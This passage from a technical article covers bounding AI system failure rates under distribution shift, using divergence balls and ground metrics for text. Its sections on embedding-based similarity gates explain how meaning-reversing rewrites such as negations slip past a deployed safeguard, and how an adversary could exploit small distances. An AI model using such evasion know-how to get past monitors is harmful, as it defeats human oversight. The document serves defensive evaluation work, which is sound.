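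The second test used US health survey data. Three models trained on 2015 data predicted whether people on low incomes had recently visited a doctor. Only a short list of variables, such as employment and health status, could shift. The table gives the stability for an unacceptable error rate of 44%. The last column applies the two-coin formula to the same test errors, as if anything could shift.

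| Model | Test error | Stability, listed variables shift | Stability, anything shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 | 0.240 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 | 0.234 |

On data from later years, up to 2018, LightGBM became much less accurate, while the accuracy of the other two models stayed about the same. LightGBM relied heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which had changed a lot. The restricted stability correctly identified LightGBM as the weakest model, but it also suggested a large gap between the other two that did not appear in the later data.

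Unrestricted stability would have ranked LightGBM first, because an unrestricted divergence ball never changes the ranking by nominal failure rate. The stability measure can rank systems differently from their nominal failure rates only if losses differ in severity or the tester limits what may shift.

### The s-value

In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) ask a similar question about statistical findings, such as whether a treatment helps on average. They look for the smallest KL divergence D at which a shift would reduce the estimated effect to zero, and define the s-value as e^(−D). It runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means a tiny shift could overturn the finding.

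They illustrate it with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different when plotted but have the same regression slope and p-value. The s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. If only the distribution of the explanatory variable may shift, the first falls to 0 and the second stays at 0.63. Variable-specific s-values can show what data to collect before applying a finding elsewhere. For example, if a job programme's effect in New York is sensitive to age, researchers could find the average age of job seekers in Boston and reweight the New York data to match.

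Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating an s-value above 0.6, which corresponds to a KL divergence below 0.51, as a sign of instability, but they add that any such threshold should depend on the expected shift. The rule doesn't suit rare failures. The system with a stability of 0.0014 has an s-value of 0.9986. With the same unacceptable rate of 0.1%, its s-value would fall below 0.6 only if the nominal failure rate were below about 1 in 10^225.

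### Whether the reversal removes the choice

A user who starts from an unacceptable failure rate doesn't have to pick a radius, but still has to decide whether the resulting stability is large enough. Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers found that evidence convincing because an unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, would have needed an implausibly strong effect to explain the data. They could judge this because they had some idea of how strong such factors usually are. A user needs similar knowledge about shifts to judge whether a stability of 0.0014 is large enough.

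Measured shifts provide some of that knowledge, but the results are discouraging for rare failures. If a classifier can tell test inputs from deployment inputs with 51.4% accuracy on each, the KL divergence already exceeds the stability of 0.0014. Even a nominal failure rate of 1 in a billion raises the stability only to 0.013. A classifier with 60% accuracy implies a divergence of at least 0.081. By this measure, almost any real deployment could push almost any system past a failure rate of 0.1%.

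In some cases the user doesn't have to judge the size of the shift. In the earlier hospital example, the highest failure rate that a change in test ordering alone could cause was 7.5%. If the unacceptable rate is 8%, no change in test ordering alone can reach it, so the stability against such changes is infinite. The user only has to judge whether anything else might change.

### Reporting the whole curve

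The worst-case rate at each radius and the stability at each unacceptable rate are the same curve with the axes swapped. A tester can publish the whole curve, and users can read it in either direction. The table gives points on the KL curve for two systems. For scale, the last column shows how far a group that makes up half the traffic would have to grow to produce the divergence in the first system's column.

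| Unacceptable failure rate | KL shift needed, p = 1 in 10,000 | KL shift needed, p = 1 in a million | 50% group grows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.00004 | 0.0009 | 50.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.0014 | 0.0059 | 52.6% |
| 1% | 0.036 | 0.082 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.60 | 1.06 | 98% |

The curve shows where better testing or training helps. Making failures 100 times rarer multiplies the shift needed to reach a 0.02% failure rate by about 22, but it multiplies the shift needed to reach 10% by less than 2. A user who expects large shifts gains little from the second system's much lower nominal rate.

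The curve also shows how much a mistake in the radius matters. For any f-divergence ball, and for Wasserstein balls of order 1, doubling the radius at most doubles the worst-case failure rate. This is because an equal mixture of P and the worst distribution in the larger ball lies inside the smaller ball and has at least half that distribution's failure rate. Likewise, if the true distance is three times the chosen radius, the failure rate is at most three times the certificate. Guo uses a similar mixing argument for smooth losses.

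When a tester compares two systems, their ranking at one radius can reverse at another. Namkoong and colleagues plotted stability for unacceptable error rates from 28% to 50%, and LightGBM was the least stable model throughout, so that result didn't depend on the rate they had picked. But the curves of the two systems in the earlier Wasserstein example cross at a radius below 0.05. If the curves cross, the user still has to decide which radii are realistic.

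A user who wants something simpler than a curve can use a straight line that lies on or above it. Li and colleagues study this form of guarantee under the name *robust satisficing*. The user sets a baseline loss, and the method finds the smallest slope k for which the average loss is at most the baseline plus k times the Wasserstein distance, however large the distance. For the 1,000 test inputs in the earlier example, a baseline of 0.8% gives:

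> failure rate ≤ 0.8% + 20% × distance

A baseline of 7.7% lowers the slope to 5%, which gives a better bound once the distance exceeds 0.46. The line holds at every distance, so the tester doesn't have to choose a radius. A user who wants a failure rate still has to supply a distance.

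## Measuring distance between prompts and other texts

A Wasserstein distance between two sets of prompts is an average moving cost, so it has no value until someone fixes the cost of turning one prompt into another. For page tilt the choice was obvious. For text, a radius of 0.05 can mean very different things:

- If the ground metric counts changed words, one prompt in 20 can have one word changed.
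- If it measures the distance between sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent sentences), an adversary may be able to add "not" to about one prompt in seven.
- If any two different prompts are at distance 1, one prompt in 20 can turn into anything at all.

If the ground metric sets the distance between any two different texts to 1, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. Gholami Davoodi, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models*, use this as a special case in which similarity between words no longer matters. They also point out that rescaling the ground metric rescales every Wasserstein distance by the same factor. A Wasserstein radius therefore can't be interpreted without its ground metric.

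### What the metric has to do

A useful ground metric assigns small distances to likely changes in prompts. If users often rephrase their prompts and the metric places rephrasings far apart, only a very large ball contains the real deployment distribution. The metric should also place prompts far apart when the model behaves differently on them, because the bound on the failure rate rises when passing prompts lie close to failing ones. The tester must be able to prove a minimum distance from a test prompt to the nearest failure, and whoever chooses the radius must understand the metric's unit well enough to do so.

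The first two requirements often conflict. Suppose half of all users rephrase their prompts, moving each of those prompts by a distance a. Suppose also that adding "not" to any prompt moves it by b and makes the system fail. A radius of a/2 is enough to cover the rephrasing, but it also lets an adversary add "not" to a share a/(2b) of the prompts, up to 100%. This share depends only on the ratio of a to b, so changing the units of distance doesn't reduce it.

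### A paraphrase and a negation

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives a convenient test case. The original sentence is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". The paraphrase is "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human raters scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. The negation only adds "not" to the original.

A hypothetical system for checking health claims ignores the word "not". It handles the original and the paraphrase correctly but fails on the negation. The table gives the two distances under several metrics. The last column gives the share of prompts that an adversary could make fail if the ball is large enough to let half of the users paraphrase.

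| Ground metric | Paraphrase | Negation | Share that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| Embedding distance, gte-base | 0.60 | 0.35 | 87% |
| Embedding distance, mxbai-embed-large | 0.47 | 0.37 | 63% |
| Embedding distance, multilingual-e5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 50% |

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. By this measure, the negation is a third as far from the original as the paraphrase is. Edit distance suits typing errors, which are small changes that rarely alter what the user wants, but it assigns a large distance to rephrasing that keeps the meaning.

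*Word mover's distance* treats a sentence as a collection of equally weighted words and measures the smallest total movement needed to turn one collection into another. Each move counts as the weight moved times the distance between the two words' embeddings. Adding "not" moves one eighth of the weight, while the paraphrase moves three eighths. The paraphrase is therefore closer to the original only if its average move is less than a third as long as the average move to "not". Many implementations drop common words first, and if "not" is one of them, the negation is at distance zero. Word order also has no effect, so the distance between "the nurse may overrule the doctor" and "the doctor may overrule the nurse" is zero.

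Cao reports the *cosine similarity* between sentence embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The table converts it to the straight-line distance between embeddings of length 1, √(2(1 − cosine)). Of the nine models Cao tried on these sentences, eight put the negation closer to the original and one gave a tie.

The models do worse on the polar bear sentences than on average. On a larger set of close paraphrases, the eight main models put the paraphrase closer to the original sentence than a simple negation 77% of the time. For pairs that human raters considered only roughly similar, the negation was closer about half the time. A negation may affect similarity even less in longer sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a long sentence about research grants and changes "may be" to "may very well be", which gives a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating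 one of the two versions raises the similarity to 0.98.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) describes a safeguard in a working system that was meant to raise an alarm when the cosine similarity between a rewritten instruction and the original fell below 0.60. The safeguard missed all 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99 and the harmful ones between 0.83 and nearly 1, so a different cutoff would not have helped much.

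Frias traces the problem to the way people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it replaces most of the words, and embedding distance mostly follows the wording. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that kept the same amount of the original wording, the two best of nine encoder set-ups put a random reversal farther from the original than a random paraphrase 79% to 90% of the time. The encoder in the working system did no better than chance. The result suggests that some embeddings can separate meaning from wording when the amount of shared wording is held constant, though it varies in real users' prompts. The test sets were small, and one annotator labelled them.

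### Stretching the directions that matter

Embeddings contain information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied the text encoders of models that match images with captions. Adding "not" shifted an embedding by about 31% of its length, and the direction of the shift was fairly similar across concepts. A distance that gives this direction extra weight could place a negated text farther from the original.

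Cao does something similar by giving more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. On a harder test, where the models had to pick the paraphrase from three candidates, weights learned from 200 examples raised average accuracy from 59% to 74%, compared with 33% for guessing. Frias also tried to repair the safeguard, with a rule that combined embedding similarity and word overlap. Its accuracy was 75% on one set of instructions and 53% on a set written separately, where guessing would give 50%.

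*Whitening* is a simpler adjustment that rescales embedding dimensions so that those with the most variation don't dominate the distance. Gholami Davoodi and colleagues use it to measure distances between single tokens when a language model chooses its next word. Whitening gives no special weight to a word that reverses the meaning, and a tester would also need a rule for combining token distances into a distance between whole prompts.

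The weights can also depend on the prompt. In *Beyond Magic Words*, Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025) search for instructions that keep working when reworded. If rewording one part, such as the required answer format, causes many errors, their method gives that part a larger weight. Changing that part then adds more to the distance, so the search makes smaller changes there.

These weights help the search but would be dangerous in a certificate. Doubling the weight of the edits that cause failures halves the number an adversary can make within the same radius, so the bound on the failure rate falls even though the system is no safer. A tester who uses learned weights should fix them before looking at the failures and measure the deployment shift with the same weights.

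### Distance inside the model

A tester can also compare prompts by their *hidden states*, the numbers that a language model calculates internally as it processes a prompt, because the model's behaviour depends on them. The scores for the next token are a linear function of the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, so two prompts for which this state is nearly the same must produce nearly the same probabilities for the first token of the answer. The rest of the answer can still differ, because it also depends on hidden states in earlier layers and at earlier positions, and a small early difference can grow.

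It isn't clear that hidden states would rank the polar bear sentences correctly. Cao tested three large language models that had been trained further to produce embeddings from their hidden states. One chose the right paraphrase 82% of the time on the harder test, but the other two did so only 55% and 59% of the time, no better than the smaller models. Hidden states from models without that further training could give different results.

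The metric also changes with the model, so a radius of 0.05 covers different deployments for two systems, or for two versions of the same system, and their certificates are not comparable. The unit has no everyday meaning either, so the user would have to learn from measured shifts how large a given distance is.

### Points that match no text

Every text has an embedding, but most points in the embedding space correspond to no text. The same is true of the token embeddings that a language model takes as input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token prompts, but they are still isolated points in a continuous space.

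An embedding ball can contain points that match no real text, which weakens the usual pairing of search and proof. A proof that covers every point in the ball still holds for the real prompts inside it, though it may be very loose because it also covers these impossible inputs. The problem is more serious for search, because a failing point that no user could type is not a failing prompt and doesn't give a lower bound on the worst case. The tester has to turn the point back into text and run the system again.

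*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes an extremely loose bound. A common proof method tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. If an attacker may replace a few characters at any positions with any others, the method has to allow the full range of values at every position, because any position could be among those changed. These ranges cover every sentence of the same length, so the proof fails for any classifier that gives different answers to different sentences of that length. Earlier methods avoided this by allowing only synonym substitutions or by running the first layers once for every possible edit.

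Different prompts can also be very close together. At a cosine similarity of 0.96, instructions to "withhold" and "administer" are 0.28 apart, so an adversary with a radius of 0.05 could reverse 18% of such instructions. If two different prompts are at distance zero, as can happen with a word mover's distance that drops "not", the adversary can swap them without using any of the radius. The ball of radius zero then contains distributions other than P, and its worst-case failure rate can be far above the nominal rate.

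### Certificates for edited text

Edit distance avoids impossible inputs because every edited text is still a text. Researchers have also proved safe distances for it. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) makes a text classifier robust by running it on thousands of copies of the input, each with most words deleted at random, and taking a vote.

An edited word can affect a copy only if it isn't deleted from that copy. If each word is deleted with probability s and an attacker edits r words, a share s^r of the copies contain none of the edited words. Each answer's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 1 − s^r, and the winner stays ahead if its original lead was more than twice that. With 90% of the words deleted, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 6 edits.

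Half of the texts had certified distances of at least 2 words for news topics and film reviews, 6 for spam, and 8 for satirical news articles, which averaged 385 words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead use a Lipschitz constant for character edits, a method that needs only one run of the classifier. They could prove that a news-topic classifier was right on 38.8% of texts after any single character edit and on 13.9% after any two.

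These results give a Wasserstein bound when combined with the bound of Campi and colleagues. Edits come in whole numbers, so a text that moves more than r edits moves at least r + 1, and:

> Q(A) ≤ share of test texts not proved safe up to r edits + ρ/(r + 1)

At most half of the satirical news articles had a certified distance below 8 words, and the classifier was wrong on 7.9% of the unedited articles. The first term is therefore at most about 58%. If the articles change by one word on average, the second term is 11% and the bound is 69%, before allowing for sampling error. This bound is weak, but without the proof it would be 100%, since every article could have one edit and every edited article could fail.

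For smaller shifts, the proof may not help. If the articles change by 0.1 words on average, at most 10% have changed. Counting all of those as failures bounds the failure rate at 17.9%, much lower than the 59% from the formula with r = 8. On these figures, the 8-word certificate helps only when the average exceeds about 0.56 edits per article.

The certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer after the edit, even if the edit changes the correct answer. A sentiment classifier with a certified distance of 2 words on a one-sentence review must give the same answer after someone inserts "not". Huang and colleagues found that their method lowered accuracy most on film reviews, from 93.5% to 88.3%, and suggest that single words such as "not" matter more there. A valid failure bound must exclude edits that change the correct answer, and identifying them requires judgement about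 meaning.

*CluCERT* (2025) tries to account for meaning in the certificate by measuring the certified radius on a filtered version of the text that should contain its core content, so the guarantee depends on what the filter keeps. For small typing errors, plain edit distance seems the most defensible choice, because its unit is clear and proofs exist. But these proofs concern classifiers with a fixed list of answers. A chatbot can hardly answer a request after losing 90% of its words, so deletion and voting don't transfer easily to open-ended use.

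### Wasserstein balls in language model training

Several recent papers use Wasserstein balls to train language models or to analyse how they learn, and they handle the missing metric in different ways. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) train on pairs of responses labelled to show which is preferred. Their ball allows the prompts, responses and labels to shift. They approximate the worst case by adding a penalty for how steeply the loss changes as the input changes. Tokens are discrete, so Xu and colleagues calculate this gradient at the embedding layer, as if words could change gradually.

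One experiment used training preferences that favoured text expressing fear and evaluation preferences that shifted towards anger. Ordinary training did much worse as the shift grew, while training with the penalty stayed stable, as did a KL version that reweights the training examples. The penalty is useful, but it doesn't certify a bound on the failure rate, because the approximation applies to radii that shrink as the sample grows and ignores the gaps between tokens.

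Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, also define balls around the distribution of preference data, using Wasserstein, KL and chi-square distances. Their Wasserstein distance can use any pseudometric, under which different examples may be at distance zero. That generality suits a theorem about learning rates, but a user would still have to choose a specific pseudometric.

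*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures distance between *preference gaps* instead of texts. The preference gap for a pair of responses is the model's implied reward for the preferred response minus its implied reward for the other. Shifts within the ball change only these gaps. The training loss changes by at most 1 per unit of gap, and the worst-case average loss is exactly the ordinary average loss plus the radius.

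The gap also makes failures easy to locate. If a failure means ranking the wrong response first, a pair with a gap of 3 is at distance 3 from failure, and the enlarged-region theorem gives the worst-case failure rate directly. Choosing the radius is difficult because it requires knowing how far the gaps will move. When a product launches in another country, for example, estimating that movement requires collecting preferences there, and those preferences could be used to measure the failure rate without the bound.

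In *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026), the ball contains distributions of tasks. Each task is a linear regression problem that the model must learn from examples in its prompt, so the distance between two tasks is the distance between their regression weights. The paper derives a bound on the worst-case loss of a simplified transformer. Under this bound, the tolerable radius grows with the square root of the model's attention-head size, and simulations followed this pattern closely. The metric suits regression but can't be applied directly to prompts that have no regression weights, such as a request to summarise an email.

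None of these four papers bounds a fixed language model's failure rate over a Wasserstein ball of prompt distributions. Wan and colleagues come closer to evaluation because they look for the worst rewording of an instruction. But they leave the choice of distance open and search only a sample of rewordings, so a worse one may exist.

### Clusters instead of moving costs

A tester can avoid a moving cost by sorting prompts into groups and comparing the group sizes. MAUVE, the score that Seegmiller and Preum used for chat logs, works this way. It turns every prompt from both sets into an embedding, clusters them together and calculates what share of each set falls into each cluster. It then uses KL divergence to compare each list of shares with mixtures of the two, and summarises the results as the area under a curve. The mixtures keep every divergence finite, even when a cluster contains prompts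 from only one set.

The result depends on the embedding and the number of clusters. A few large clusters hide changes within each one, while many small clusters add noise. The divergence between the cluster shares is only a lower bound on the divergence between the full distributions, so it can't justify a radius.

MAUVE can also miss a rise in the failure rate if the embeddings barely change when "not" is added to a prompt. Suppose a cluster of dosing instructions contains 1,000 test prompts, and the system fails only on the 10 that include "not". In deployment the cluster is just as common, but 200 in every 1,000 of its prompts include "not". The failure rate in the cluster rises from 1% to 20%, but MAUVE doesn't change because the cluster shares are the same.

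A KL or chi-square ball around the cluster shares would also miss this, because it assumes that the prompts within each cluster stay the same. Splitting each cluster by whether a prompt contains "not" would solve the problem in this example, but only for a tester who already suspects the word matters.
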